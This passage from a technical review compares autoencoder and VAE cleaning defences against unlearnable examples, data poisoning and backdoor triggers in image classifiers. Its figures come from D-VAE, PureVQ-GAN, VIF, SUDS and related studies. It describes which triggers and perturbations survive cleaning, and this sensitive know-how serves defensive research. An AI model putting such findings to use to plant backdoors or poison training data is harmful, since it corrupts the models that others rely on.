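Here $\mu^0$ and $\mu^1$ are the class means of a group of features, $m$ is the midpoint between them, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within a class. Before the attack, $v_s$ has the same mean in both classes, so $w_s$ is zero and the second term vanishes. Suppose the attacker gives one feature in $v_s$ the means $+\delta$ and $-\delta$ in the two classes, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each. Its weight becomes $2\delta/\sigma^2$. On ordinary test images the feature is unrelated to the class, but the classifier still multiplies it by that weight. The damage is therefore greatest when the planted feature's class means are far apart and it varies little within each class.

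Features like this are a poor match for the latent code. The rate term compares codes with a standard Gaussian, which has one hump, whereas the planted feature has two narrow ones. If the encoder shifts and rescales the feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, its divergence from the standard Gaussian is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - I$$

where $I$ is the information that the feature gives about the class, which cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. With $\delta = \sigma$ the two humps overlap so much that the divergence is only 0.01 nats. With $\delta = 10\sigma$ it is 1.61. This is the mismatch that Do and colleagues separate out from the average rate. An encoder under a tight limit has to avoid the mismatch by moving the humps closer together or making them wider, and either change weakens the feature. Yu and colleagues conclude that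 perturbations which make strong attacks tend to suffer larger errors under a rate limit.

The argument makes strong simplifying assumptions. Real datasets have more than two classes, and their features are neither Gaussian nor independent. The formula also assumes that the encoder only shifts and rescales. A nonlinear encoder can stretch two narrow humps into one broad one, and a nonlinear decoder can reverse the change. Natural class differences can also have two humps, so the theory supports the defence only if the planted feature separates the classes more sharply than the natural ones do.

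### Results on CIFAR-10

Yu and colleagues tested D-VAE on eight kinds of unlearnable example. Every image kept its correct label. They cleaned the images before training and then measured accuracy on normal test images. The perturbations did not serve as triggers, so they reported no attack success rate in the main experiments, which are not direct evidence about backdoors.

An undefended classifier averaged 15.69% accuracy over the eight attacks. Cleaning the training images with D-VAE raised the average to 90.01%, compared with 94.57% for a classifier trained on the unaltered images. JPEG compression and AVATAR, the best of the other cleaners in the comparison, averaged 82.64% and 84.67%.

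The table gives test accuracy in per cent for each attack. It includes two versions of D-VAE from which Yu and colleagues removed a step. One skips the first round and starts with the looser rate. The other makes both subtractions but skips the final reconstruction.

| Perturbation | No cleaning | Full D-VAE | First round removed | Final reconstruction removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural tangent generalisation attack | 11.10 | 89.21 | 78.62 | 13.87 |
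| Error-minimising noise | 12.26 | 91.42 | 91.85 | 80.77 |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 25.44 | 90.48 | 90.97 | 23.02 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 22.43 | 86.38 | 82.06 | 23.84 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 6.63 | 90.74 | 90.76 | 5.29 |
| Linearly separable noise (coloured blocks) | 13.14 | 91.20 | 66.76 | 93.58 |
| Autoregressive noise | 12.50 | 91.77 | 91.39 | 14.23 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 22.03 | 88.95 | 51.71 | 66.39 |
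| Mean | 15.69 | 90.01 | 80.52 | 40.12 |

The first round makes almost no difference for error-minimising noise, targeted adversarial poisoning, self-ensemble protection and autoregressive noise. A fairly loose VAE is enough to deal with all four. Subtraction does nothing useful against the two attacks that D-VAE cannot separate, and it hardly helps against autoregressive noise, which Yu and colleagues count as separable. Even when an estimate of the perturbation is good enough to poison clean images, it can evidently be too incomplete for subtraction to remove the poison.

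With the coloured blocks, by contrast, subtraction alone brings accuracy to 93.58%, within a point of the unaltered data, and the final reconstruction then lowers it by more than two points. Without the first round, accuracy is only 66.76%. A loose VAE rebuilds the blocks because they are smooth and resemble the large, soft shapes in ordinary photographs. The linear model predicted the same for a uniform bright patch.

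The one-pixel shortcut sets one pixel to an extreme value in the images of each class. It resembles the blue-pixel backdoor that Guo and colleagues describe, but it covers the whole dataset. A loose VAE weakens it less than the other attacks, and without the first round, accuracy reaches only 51.71%.

Coloured blocks and single pixels are the perturbations that a moderate rate limit fails to remove, which fits the theory poorly. They are the same, or nearly the same, for every image in a class, so they have almost no spread within it, and by the two-hump argument they should fit the code worst of all. The likely explanation, as with clean-label triggers, is that the decoder can draw the block or pixel from class features already in the code, at little extra rate. The theory, however, assumes that the code must carry the planted feature separately.

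Yu and colleagues also tried skipping the second round and saving the reconstructions from the first, tighter D-VAE after its subtraction. Accuracy was then between 80.98% and 84.22% for every attack. This narrow range suggests that little poison remained and that the loss of detail limited accuracy. Leaving out only the second subtraction reduced accuracy less, lowering the mean from 90.01% to 89.02%, with most of the drop coming from the one-pixel shortcut.

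To test whether the cleaning helps more than one kind of classifier, Yu and colleagues trained three other networks on the cleaned images. A ResNet-50 averaged 89.58% accuracy, a DenseNet-121 89.98% and the much smaller MobileNet-v2 80.66%. With no perturbations in the training set, the three scored 93.08%, 93.73% and 83.61%.

### More classes, larger pictures and stronger noise

CIFAR-100 has as many small photographs as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes. Cleaning raised mean accuracy over seven attacks from 9.34% to 66.20%, compared with 77.61% for unaltered data. This shortfall of 11.4 points is much larger than the 4.6 points on CIFAR-10. Most of it comes from the cleaning rather than from surviving noise, because running D-VAE on unaltered CIFAR-100 images lowers accuracy to 70.72%. The same step lowers accuracy by only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10.

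Yu and colleagues also tested four of the attacks on 100 classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Cleaning raised mean accuracy from 4.67% to 75.00%, compared with 80.52% for unaltered data. The paper's conclusion gives this gap as around 4%, but the reported figures differ by 5.5 points. Accuracy after cleaning ranged from 72.56% for robust error-minimising noise to 76.56% for targeted adversarial poisoning. Unaltered images reached 76.78% after the same cleaning, so D-VAE had removed nearly all the harm from targeted adversarial poisoning, and the rest of the gap came from reconstructing the images.

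Doubling the noise limit on CIFAR-10 to 16/255 barely affected accuracy after cleaning for three of the attacks, where it stayed above 90%. For robust error-minimising noise, accuracy fell from 86.38% to 79.18%. Yu and colleagues measure the strength of the coloured blocks by the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Quadrupling the limit on this measure lowered accuracy from 91.20% to 86.43%.

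### Datasets that are only partly altered

In all the tests so far, the attacker had altered every training image. People who collect pictures from the internet are more likely to end up with a mixture of altered and unaltered images, so Yu and colleagues also altered between 20% and 80% of CIFAR-10. Here they looked for the altered images first and then cleaned them.

In the first round, D-VAE predicts a perturbation for every image, including those that never had one. Adding these predictions back to the images produces a new unlearnable dataset, and a classifier trained on it learns to rely on the perturbations. This classifier serves as the detector. It is accurate on the images that the attacker altered, because they contain the perturbations it relies on, and notably less accurate on the untouched ones, so a defender can flag the images it classifies correctly.

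The detector misses almost no altered images, but it flags many unaltered ones when altered images are scarce. With coloured blocks on 20% of the images, it found all 10,000 altered images but also flagged about 11,200 unaltered ones, so only 47.2% of its flags were correct. With error-minimising noise on 20% of the images, 70.9% were correct. When 80% of the images were altered, at least 96.8% were correct for both attacks. False alarms do limited harm on CIFAR-10 because cleaning an unaltered image reduces accuracy only slightly.

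Final accuracy was between 90.55% and 93.50% for all seven attacks at every share of poisoned images from 20% to 80%. The results at 20% are weaker evidence that the cleaning works, because a classifier can learn a good deal from the 80% of images that are untouched, and much of the accuracy may not have depended on cleaning.

A mixture is closer to a backdoored dataset than a fully altered one is, but a share of 20% is still far above many backdoor poisoning rates. Class-wise subtraction is also much less effective when the attack is rare. Suppose an attacker puts a trigger on 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images from other classes, and relabels them all as cats. They then make up about 9% of the 5,500 images labelled "cat". An auxiliary decoder that relied on the class vector alone would predict the average for that label, which contains the trigger at about 9% of its strength. Subtracting this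 prediction would leave about 91% of the trigger on the poisoned images and add a faint negative of it to the real cats. To do better, the auxiliary decoder would need some sign of the trigger in the latent code, but the tight rate is supposed to remove it. Removing a rare trigger would therefore depend mostly on the final reconstruction.

### Newer perturbations

Since D-VAE appeared, other researchers have designed unlearnable noise to survive cleaning, mostly by making it more like a natural image. Wang, Ni and colleagues explain why this might work. Natural photographs concentrate their energy in low spatial frequencies (broad shapes and gradual changes). The older perturbations they measured are relatively strong in the middle and high frequencies, where photographs have little energy. The linear model suggests that a rate-limited VAE drops such patterns. The method Wang, Ni and colleagues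 propose penalises noise that changes the texture statistics computed by the early layers of an image network. They aimed it at networks already trained on other pictures, but noise that matches natural texture would probably also be harder for a VAE to remove.

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targets low frequencies more directly. Its method, DUNE, adds ordinary pixel noise and also applies the same shift in overall red, green and blue levels to every image in a class. Overall brightness and colour vary widely between photographs, so even a tight VAE has to encode them to keep its pixel error low. The shift would then appear in the reconstruction rather than in the residual, which D-VAE searches for such changes.

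Their experiments don't show whether this happens, because D-VAE was not among the seven defences they tried. The most similar was ECLIPSE, a cleaner based on a diffusion model. It restored a ResNet-18 to between 82% and 88% accuracy on ten of twelve older attacks, but only to 57.49% on DUNE. JPEG compression alone reached 28.88%. The simplest remedy was to standardise the colour channels of each image separately, which removes a uniform shift, and then apply JPEG compression. This raised accuracy to 67.97%, so standardising the images first might also help a defender using D-VAE.

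CUDA, one of the older attacks in the same comparison, did even better against ECLIPSE, which raised accuracy only to 34.18%. CUDA filters each image instead of adding noise to it. Yu and colleagues did not include CUDA in their main comparison, and D-VAE's subtraction step seems poorly suited to it, because the change a filter makes depends on the image.

In *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested their perturbations on CIFAR-10 against D-VAE and two other defences built for unlearnable examples, and report that the perturbations resist all three. This is the clearest sign so far that D-VAE's results on eight older attacks may not carry over to newer ones, though the claim comes from the attack's designers, who had an incentive to choose settings that suited it.

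Some earlier claims of robustness have failed in later tests. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024), which lists D-VAE among the countermeasures that such data will face, hides meaningful image patterns, rather than noise, in the pictures. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested that method two years later, JPEG compression raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 10.28% to 81.19%, and ECLIPSE raised it to 87.22%.

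## How well does the cleaning suppress backdoors?

D-VAE's results concern unlearnable examples. There is less evidence on backdoors, and most of it comes from experiments that did not clean training data. Researchers took a classifier that already had a backdoor and passed each input image through an autoencoder to see whether the trigger still worked.

### Where the cleaner goes

A defender can use the same autoencoder to clean images before training, to filter queries to the trained classifier, or to do both. D-VAE cleans the images before training and leaves later queries unfiltered. If this works, the classifier never learns the backdoor. Filtering only the queries leaves the training data and the backdoored classifier unchanged, and the autoencoder rebuilds each query image to try to remove the trigger.

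The choice of defense depends partly on what the defender controls. Someone who bought a finished classifier has to filter its queries or repair it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes repairs that approximately reconstruct the trigger, then either remove the neurons that respond to it or fine-tune the model on triggered pictures with correct labels. A query filter leaves the backdoor in the classifier, so the backdoor works again as soon as someone runs the classifier without the filter. Every query also needs an extra pass through the autoencoder.

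A filter that blocks a backdoor when applied to queries may still fail when applied to the training set. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a trigger has a contrast of 0.5 and the filter halves it to 0.25. A classifier that learned its backdoor from full-contrast triggers might respond only above 0.3, so filtering its queries would stop the attack. If the defender filters the training set instead, every poisoned image still has a trigger with a contrast of 0.25. In a dirty-label attack it also still has the target label, so a new classifier can learn to respond to the fainter trigger. When the attacker then submits an unfiltered image, the trigger has its full contrast of 0.5 and probably activates the backdoor.

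In a clean-label attack, a new classifier can rely on the images' normal features and may ignore a trigger that the filter has weakened to a tenth of its strength. But a classifier that already has the backdoor may still respond to the weakened trigger, especially if the attacker trained it to.

Filtering both the training set and the queries can give less protection than the sum of the two separately. If the filter leaves a consistent trace of the trigger, the classifier learns that trace in training, and the same trace appears in the filtered queries. The more dependable benefit is better accuracy on clean images, because the training images and the queries are equally blurred.

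The two designs also tend to train the autoencoder on different data. People who buy a classifier usually have some clean images for checking it and can train a query filter on those. A defender with a poisoned training set may have no other images to train the VAE on, so it may learn to reproduce the trigger.

Published comparisons sometimes blur the distinction between cleaning training images and cleaning test images. *SemPurify* applies DataElixir, a diffusion-based cleaner, only to test images and retrains no classifier, so its scores for DataElixir do not show what the method would do to a training set. It also uses a third measure, poison accuracy, which is the share of purified triggered images that the poisoned model assigns to their original class. This measure is useful alongside the attack success rate because a filter could reduce that rate to zero by making every image unrecognisable.

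### Before training: PureVQ-GAN

*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published test of cleaning before training. It cleans images with a vector-quantised autoencoder, which for CIFAR-10 uses an 8 by 8 grid and a codebook of 512 entries, the sizes that gave the 576-bit limit earlier. While the autoencoder is being trained, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real training images from rebuilt ones. The autoencoder learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, which makes the rebuilt images sharper.

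PureVQ-GAN is a relative of the VAE, not a standard one. Its encoder outputs no probability distribution and adds no random noise, and its loss contains no rate. The loss is

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{codebook}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{discriminator}}$$

The second term keeps the encoder's vectors close to the codebook entries that replace them, and the third penalises reconstructions that the discriminator classifies as reconstructions.

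Branch and colleagues tested three attacks, each with a poisoning rate of 1%. All three leave the labels correct and add noise that changes each channel value only slightly, typically by at most 8 or 16 levels out of 255. Only Narcissus is a backdoor attack in the usual sense, with a trigger that the attacker can add to any picture later. The other two have no trigger and are meant to make the classifier get one particular, unaltered picture wrong. Gradient Matching perturbs training images so that training on them pushes the classifier's weights toward this mistake. Bullseye Polytope perturbs images so that they surround the chosen picture in the classifier's feature space.

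Without a defence, Narcissus succeeded 43.95% of the time on average, but this varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33.60 points. After cleaning, a ResNet-18 gave the attacker's label to 1.64% of triggered images. Its clean accuracy was 94.61%, compared with 94.89% after training on the uncleaned images. Gradient Matching's success rate fell from 44% to zero, and clean accuracy fell from 94.84% to 92.80%. Branch and colleagues ran Bullseye Polytope against a classifier that the victim fine-tunes. Its success rate fell from 46% to zero, and clean accuracy rose from 89.84% to 91.43%. For these last two attacks, which use no trigger, the success rate is presumably the share of trials in which the classifier got the chosen picture wrong.

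These are good results, but the perturbations seem to be fragile. JPEG compression alone reduced Narcissus's success rate to 1.78% and the other two attacks' to zero. PureVQ-GAN's advantage over JPEG was in clean accuracy, which was 1.0 to 2.8 points higher. Because ordinary image compression also defeats these attacks, we can infer little from these results about how PureVQ-GAN would handle a high-contrast patch, a blended picture or a warp, none of which Branch and colleagues tested.

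It is also unclear how much of the Narcissus result comes from cleaning the training images. Branch and colleagues trained their classifiers on cleaned images, but their instructions for using PureVQ-GAN include cleaning test images as well, and they do not say whether they did so when measuring attack success. This matters little for Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope, because their target test images contain no perturbation to remove. Narcissus test images do contain a trigger, so if PureVQ-GAN cleaned them too, that might be a large part of why the attack success rate was only 1.64%. Measuring attack success with cleaning applied only to the training images, only to the test images, and to both would show how much each step contributes.

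The cleaner was trained on the same poisoned images as the classifier. Branch and colleagues argue that this is safe because the discriminator learns what natural images look like from the 99% that are clean, and so pushes the reconstructions towards clean images. But the discriminator is also given the poisoned images as real examples, with no label marking them as poisoned, so the argument depends on the poison being rare. In a clean-label attack with a single target class, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set is 500 images, or a tenth of that class, so the perturbation is much more common among images that resemble the poisoned ones.

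Attack success stayed near zero as the autoencoder grew from 5 million to 300 million parameters, while accuracy rose from about 88% at 5 million to about 92% at 50 million and then levelled off. A codebook with only 64 entries, which limits the code to 384 bits, also brought attack success to practically zero. Branch and colleagues conclude that quantisation is the main thing disabling the poison. But a smaller codebook holds less information, so one would expect it to remove at least as much. Enlarging the codebook to 2,048 entries hardly loosened the limit, because the autoencoder used only about 500 to 600 of them. A harder test would use a finer grid, which could hold much more detail.

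The reported average PSNR, above 40 decibels, is difficult to reconcile with the other measurements. It means a typical error below 2.6 levels per channel value. Fitting 3,072 values that accurately into 576 bits would be remarkable, since it leaves less than a fifth of a bit for each value. Removing noise that shifts most values by 8 levels also requires changing them by about 8 levels, which gives a PSNR of roughly 30 decibels. An average over the whole dataset could hide the lower PSNR on poisoned images, which make up only 1% of the data, so the PSNR on those images alone would be more informative.

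Branch and colleagues also say that PureVQ-GAN is more than 50 times faster than PureGen, an earlier family of cleaners that refine each image over hundreds of steps. They give no timings and appear to base this on the number of steps, since PureVQ-GAN needs only one pass. But one pass through their main network, which has 300 million parameters, could well take longer than one step of a smaller network.

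Nobody seems to have published the more direct test of cleaning a backdoored training set with a standard VAE, training a new classifier on the output, and measuring its response to unfiltered triggers. If such a test exists, perhaps in a paper on another subject, it is not well known. Branch and colleagues come fairly close with a version of their cleaner that has no discriminator, but it is still vector-quantised. They report only that it remained a strong defence and that its blurry images lowered the classifier's accuracy.

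### At query time: Variational Input Filtering

Query filters have been studied for longer. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) considered a company that buys a classifier from a supplier who has hidden a backdoor in it. They trained an ordinary autoencoder on handwritten digits and put it in front of the classifier. Their trigger was a whole picture from outside the normal data, such as a printed 4, rather than a pattern added to a handwritten digit. The autoencoder reduced the rate at which such pictures set off the backdoor from more than 99% to 9.8%, and lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by about 2 points.

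Variational Input Filtering (VIF) applies the same idea with a VAE. Do and colleagues assume that the attacker trained the classifier and that the defender has a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. They train the VAE on those images with the loss

$$-\ln p_C(y \mid \hat{x}) + \lambda_1 \|x-\hat{x}\|_2 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The last two terms are a distortion and the rate. In the first term, $p_C(y \mid \hat{x})$ is the probability that the backdoored classifier $C$ assigns to the correct label $y$ given the rebuilt image. The backdoor does no harm here, because $C$ behaves normally on clean images. The term encourages the VAE to keep the details $C$ uses to recognise each class, even if they hardly affect the pixel error.

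Do and colleagues tested VIF on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and a set of celebrity faces with eight classes. The clean images came from each dataset's test set. They used 70% of it to train the filter, which for CIFAR-10 is 7,000 images, and the other 30% to measure the results. The supplement by Do and colleagues gives the details of five attacks, each with a poisoning rate of 10%:

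- The patch attack uses 20 different small patches with random pixel values, each in its own place. On CIFAR-10 they measure 5 by 5 pixels.
- Blended noise mixes a full-size image of random noise into the picture at 10% strength.
- Blended pictures do the same with five colourful photographs of things like sweets and crayons.
- The input-aware attack computes a different trigger for every image.
- WaNet is a warping attack.

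Every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time before filtering. The next table shows the attack success rate (%) after filtering with VIF and with the same method without the rate term.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, no rate term | CIFAR-10, VIF | Traffic signs, no rate term | Traffic signs, VIF | Faces, no rate term | Faces, VIF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patches | 2.30 | 2.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.62 | 9.28 |
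| Blended noise | 1.01 | 1.22 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 13.83 | 11.51 |
| Blended pictures | 37.48 | 10.52 | 52.27 | 12.12 | 59.39 | 14.32 |
| Input-aware | 16.35 | 3.07 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 11.95 | 11.55 |
| Warping | 4.82 | 3.96 | 9.83 | 3.67 | 15.21 | 8.30 |

With VIF, at most 2.36% of attacks on handwritten digits succeeded. The figures for faces overstate the attacks' success, because the classifier gets only about 79% of clean faces right and so puts some triggered faces in the target class by ordinary mistake.

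The rate term makes almost no difference for patches and blended noise. Random pixel values look nothing like the filter's clean training images, so even an autoencoder without a rate limit fails to reproduce them. It reproduces blended photographs much better because they have the kinds of colour and shape found in natural images. For these triggers, the rate term cuts attack success by a factor of 3.5 to more than 4. The checkerboard and the bright patch differed in the same way in the linear model.

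Suppressing backdoors with VIF also lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10 the drop was 6.4 to 8.0 points, compared with 3.2 to 4.8 points without the rate term. The drop was much smaller on easier datasets, at no more than 0.6 points on traffic signs and 0.2 on digits. Images can also be misclassified even when the attack fails. With blended pictures on CIFAR-10, 10.52% of attacks still succeed after VIF filtering, but the classifier labels only about 79% of the filtered images correctly, so roughly one in ten ends up in some other wrong class.

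### What the classification term does

For some triggers, the classification term matters as much as the rate term. In their supplement, Do and colleagues compare the filter without its rate term to the autoencoder of Liu and colleagues, which minimises distortion alone. Against warping, minimising distortion alone left attack success at 34.85% on CIFAR-10, 62.33% on traffic signs and 76.49% on faces. Adding the classification term reduced these to 4.82%, 9.83% and 15.21%. A slight warp barely changes the pixel error, so training an autoencoder to reconstruct images accurately does little to make it undo the warp. The classification term may help by encouraging the filter to redraw each image in a form that the classifier can easily recognise.

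VIF is a poor guide to training-set cleaning. Do and colleagues tested the distortion term alone, distortion with the classification term, and all three terms together. They did not report distortion with only the rate term, which is the standard VAE that someone cleaning a training set would start from. That person also has no finished classifier to supply the classification term. They could train one on the poisoned data, but they would also need clean images with correct labels. If they used the labels of a dirty-label training set, the term would reward the filter for preserving the trigger, because the trigger makes the classifier predict the wrong label.

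The filters need fewer clean images than the 7,000 used in the main experiment. The supplement describes filters trained on as few as 350 of those images (5%), with the total number of training steps unchanged. With 350 images, the success rate of the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10 rose only from 3.07% to 4.67%, but the loss in clean accuracy grew from 7.7 points to 11.3.

The rate weight is also hard to choose, though this is less obvious. Do and colleagues chose $\lambda_2 = 0.003$ by comparing recovery accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on triggered images after filtering. Real defenders have no triggered images, so they cannot measure this. They would have to borrow 0.003 or judge by clean accuracy. If they used clean accuracy alone, they would choose a low rate weight, which lets more triggers through. Borrowing 0.003 has some support, since it worked on all four datasets and against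 quite different triggers.

VIF does not require an attack to have a single target class. In an all-target attack, the trigger makes the model assign every picture to the next class, so a picture of class 3 is classified as class 4. VIF kept the success rate of these attacks to at most 6.3% on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but two of them still worked about half the time or more on handwritten digits.

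Do and colleagues also built a non-VAE filter that learns from artificial triggers. A second network generates patterns that fool the backdoored classifier, and the filter learns to remove them. The filter let through 1.96% of blended-picture attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.52% for VIF, and lowered clean accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 7.5 for VIF. Information about what the classifier responds to therefore allows a filter to remove less of the picture. The method needs the backdoored classifier, so a defender who has only a poisoned dataset cannot use it directly.

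### Flagging pictures instead of repairing them

A query filter can also serve as a detector. The defender classifies each picture before and after filtering, accepts the original label if the two labels agree, and rejects the picture as suspicious if they differ. Clean pictures that pass this check keep the label they would have had without the filter, so the filter's blur can cause clean pictures to be rejected but doesn't add wrong labels.

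The version of the detector that Do and colleagues built around VIF missed 1.3% to 10.9% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, and blended pictures were again the hardest to detect. It also rejected 10.6% to 12.3% of clean images. The detector is useful when a trigger is so large that the filter can erase it but cannot reconstruct what it covered. It would be less suitable for a service that has to answer every query.

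*Defending Deep Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attack by Using De-Trigger Autoencoder* (Kwon, 2025) uses a similar check. The autoencoder removes the trigger, and a change in the classification result indicates that the image had one. Removing the trigger changes the result only if the classifier already has the backdoor, so the method belongs with the query filters. It detected 91.5% of triggered images for handwritten digits, 82.3% for clothing and 90.9% for CIFAR-10, with accuracies on legitimate images of 96.1%, 89.6% and 91.2% respectively. Kwon's abstract does not describe the autoencoder as variational.

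In principle, a defender could run such a check on a training set by training a classifier on the poisoned data, rebuilding each training image with the filter, and dropping or relabeling the images whose predicted class changes. The filter would only be used to find poisoned images, so small traces of the trigger in a reconstruction would do no harm as long as the prediction changed. The detection rates above don't measure how well this would work, because they come from test images and from filters that were not trained on the poisoned set.

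### SUDS and the hidden digits

*SUDS* (Robinette, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a VAE to counter steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. A hiding method combines a cover picture and a secret picture into a container, which looks like the cover but from which a matching program can extract the secret. The VAE, which has 128 code coordinates, rebuilds the container so that the secret disappears and the cover remains. It was trained only on clean images, with the ordinary loss of squared error plus the rate.

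Robinette and colleagues first tested SUDS on handwritten digits hidden inside other digits. They used three hiding methods, one that overwrites the least significant bits of each pixel and two that use neural networks. After SUDS rebuilt the combined images, none of the methods' extraction programs could recover the hidden digit. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2% of the brightness range defeated only one of the three methods. SUDS removed the hidden digits at every code length tested, from 2 to 128 coordinates, although it reproduced the visible digits poorly at 2 and 4.

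Robinette and colleagues also examined the codes directly. With eight-coordinate codes, the means and standard deviations for a given digit were practically the same whether or not the image contained a hidden picture. This disappointed them, because it means that nobody can use these statistics to detect hidden pictures. But it is also what one would expect if the encoder leaves the hidden picture out of the code, in which case the decoder cannot rebuild it.

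In the poisoning test, 40% of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, were containers made with one of the neural hiding methods. Each container hid a randomly chosen digit and was labeled with that digit. For example, a container might look like a 4, hide a 6 and carry the label "6". A classifier trained on this set learned to report the hidden digit when there was one. The attacker can therefore choose any of the ten classes at query time by choosing which digit to hide, which makes the hidden picture an unusually flexible trigger.

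The test used 5,000 clean images and 5,000 containers. Without SUDS, the classifier predicted the hidden digit for 93.26% of the containers. When SUDS rebuilt every image first, this fell to 0.56%, and accuracy on the clean images dropped from 98.03% to 97.18%.

Robinette and colleagues describe this as a 1375% increase in resistance. They define resistance as the share of attacks that fail, which rose from 6.74% to 99.44%, and calculate

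$$\frac{(100-0.56)-(100-93.26)}{100-93.26}\times 100 = \frac{99.44-6.74}{6.74}\times 100 \approx 1375$$

The percentage increase in failed attacks is so large mainly because few attacks failed without the defense. If the undefended attack had succeeded 99.26% of the time and SUDS had still reduced that to 0.56%, the same formula would give an increase of more than 13,000%, even though SUDS would have let through just as many attacks. The fall in attack success from 93.26% to 0.56% is easier to compare with other studies.

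The attacker's 0.56% success rate is lower than perfect cleaning would give if the hidden digits in the test were random. About one in ten would then match the digit on the cover, so a classifier that read every cover correctly would give the attacker a success rate of about 10%. Perhaps Robinette and colleagues left matching pairs out of the test, or perhaps the classifier often gave rebuilt containers a label that matched neither the cover nor the secret. The share of containers for which it recovered the cover digit would distinguish these explanations, but they do not report it.

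SUDS, the only standard VAE among these filters, almost eliminated the attack, but it never cleaned the training set. The classifier trained on all 24,000 containers and kept its backdoor, while the VAE learned from clean digits. If the VAE had learned from the poisoned set, 40% of its examples would have contained hidden pictures, whereas a rate limit most easily removes rare patterns. Cleaning that set would also have left thousands of pictures labeled as digits they no longer contained. The task was easy, too, because handwritten digits are simple enough for a short code to rebuild well. When Robinette and colleagues tried SUDS on CIFAR-10 photographs, in a test without a poisoned classifier, it removed the secrets but reproduced the covers less faithfully.

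### The results side by side

All figures in the table are percentages. For studies that used several datasets, the table shows the CIFAR-10 results. The clean accuracies for VIF are the accuracy before filtering minus the reported drops in accuracy. Kwon's figure for "success after cleaning" is the share of triggered images that the detector missed.

| Study | Design | Trigger | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy |
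|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Branch and colleagues, PureVQ-GAN | Before training, perhaps also at query time | Narcissus noise | 43.95 | 1.64 | 94.89 to 94.61 |
| Branch and colleagues, PureVQ-GAN | Same | None (Gradient Matching) | 44.00 | 0.00 | 94.84 to 92.80 |
| Branch and colleagues, PureVQ-GAN | Same | None (Bullseye Polytope) | 46.00 | 0.00 | 89.84 to 91.43 |
| Liu and colleagues, ordinary autoencoder | Query time | Printed digits | Over 99 | 9.8 | Down about 2 points |
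| Do and colleagues, VIF | Query time | Patches | 100.0 | 2.52 | 94.83 to 87.13 |
| Do and colleagues, VIF | Query time | Blended noise | 100.0 | 1.22 | 94.57 to 88.14 |
| Do and colleagues, VIF | Query time | Blended pictures | 99.90 | 10.52 | 95.13 to 87.60 |
| Do and colleagues, VIF | Query time | Input-aware | 99.40 | 3.07 | 94.57 to 86.90 |
| Do and colleagues, VIF | Query time | Warping | 99.67 | 3.96 | 94.27 to 86.30 |
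| Kwon, de-trigger autoencoder | Query time, as a detector | Backdoor trigger | – | 9.1 | 91.2 with the defence |
| Robinette and colleagues, SUDS | Query time | Hidden digit (MNIST) | 93.26 | 0.56 | 98.03 to 97.18 |

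## When does a trigger survive the cleaning?

Query filters stopped most of the triggers in the tests above, but triggers have survived nearly intact in other experiments. In one case, the trigger survived an encoder that reduced every image to two numbers.

### Two numbers can hold a trigger

Kreza, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoors on Manifold Learning*, tested whether a backdoor still works after an encoder compresses each image to two numbers. They put a small block of pixels on some of the handwritten digits in MNIST and some of the photographs in CIFAR-10, and ran both dirty-label and clean-label versions of the attack. The encoder came from an ordinary autoencoder, and a classifier learned to predict the label from the two numbers alone. Test images went through the same encoder before classification.

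With 5% of the training images marked, the dirty-label attack succeeded 99% of the time on digits and up to 96% on CIFAR-10. The clean-label attack reached 50% on digits and averaged 70% on CIFAR-10, but it wasn't subtle. Both datasets have ten classes, so marking 5% of all images meant marking about half of the target class. On digits, the dirty-label attack still succeeded nearly 95% of the time with a 2 by 2 block on only 0.5% of the images (300 pictures).

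On CIFAR-10, the classifier got only 50% of clean test images right, so the two-number code had lost much of what identifies a photograph, but it still kept the trigger block. However, two target classes, birds and frogs, resisted the attack. When Kreza and colleagues lengthened the code to 128 numbers, accuracy on clean images rose to 68%, and attacks on those two classes succeeded more than 80% of the time with a 3 by 3 block on 2% of the images.

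They also tried UMAP, an algorithm that lays images out on a plane so that similar ones lie close together, and found it harder to attack. On digits, a 4 by 4 block on 10% of the images succeeded 75% of the time on average with wrong labels, while the clean-label attack succeeded only about 1% of the time. Kreza and colleagues attribute the difference to the autoencoder's training, which rewards it for reconstructing whatever is in the image.

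A short code is therefore no safeguard by itself, at least in an ordinary autoencoder that, like theirs, has learned from poisoned images. This is weaker evidence about a VAE, which adds noise to its code, whereas an ordinary encoder outputs exact numbers. Suppose a trigger shifts one coordinate of the code by 0.1. With exact codes, a classifier can learn a boundary that separates shifted from unshifted images. If a VAE adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, even the best rule for telling them apart is right only about 57% of the time when both are equally common. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.001 would make the shift detectable again, but it would raise the rate of a coordinate with mean zero from 0.75 to 6.4 nats, so a VAE with a limited rate can have few such coordinates.

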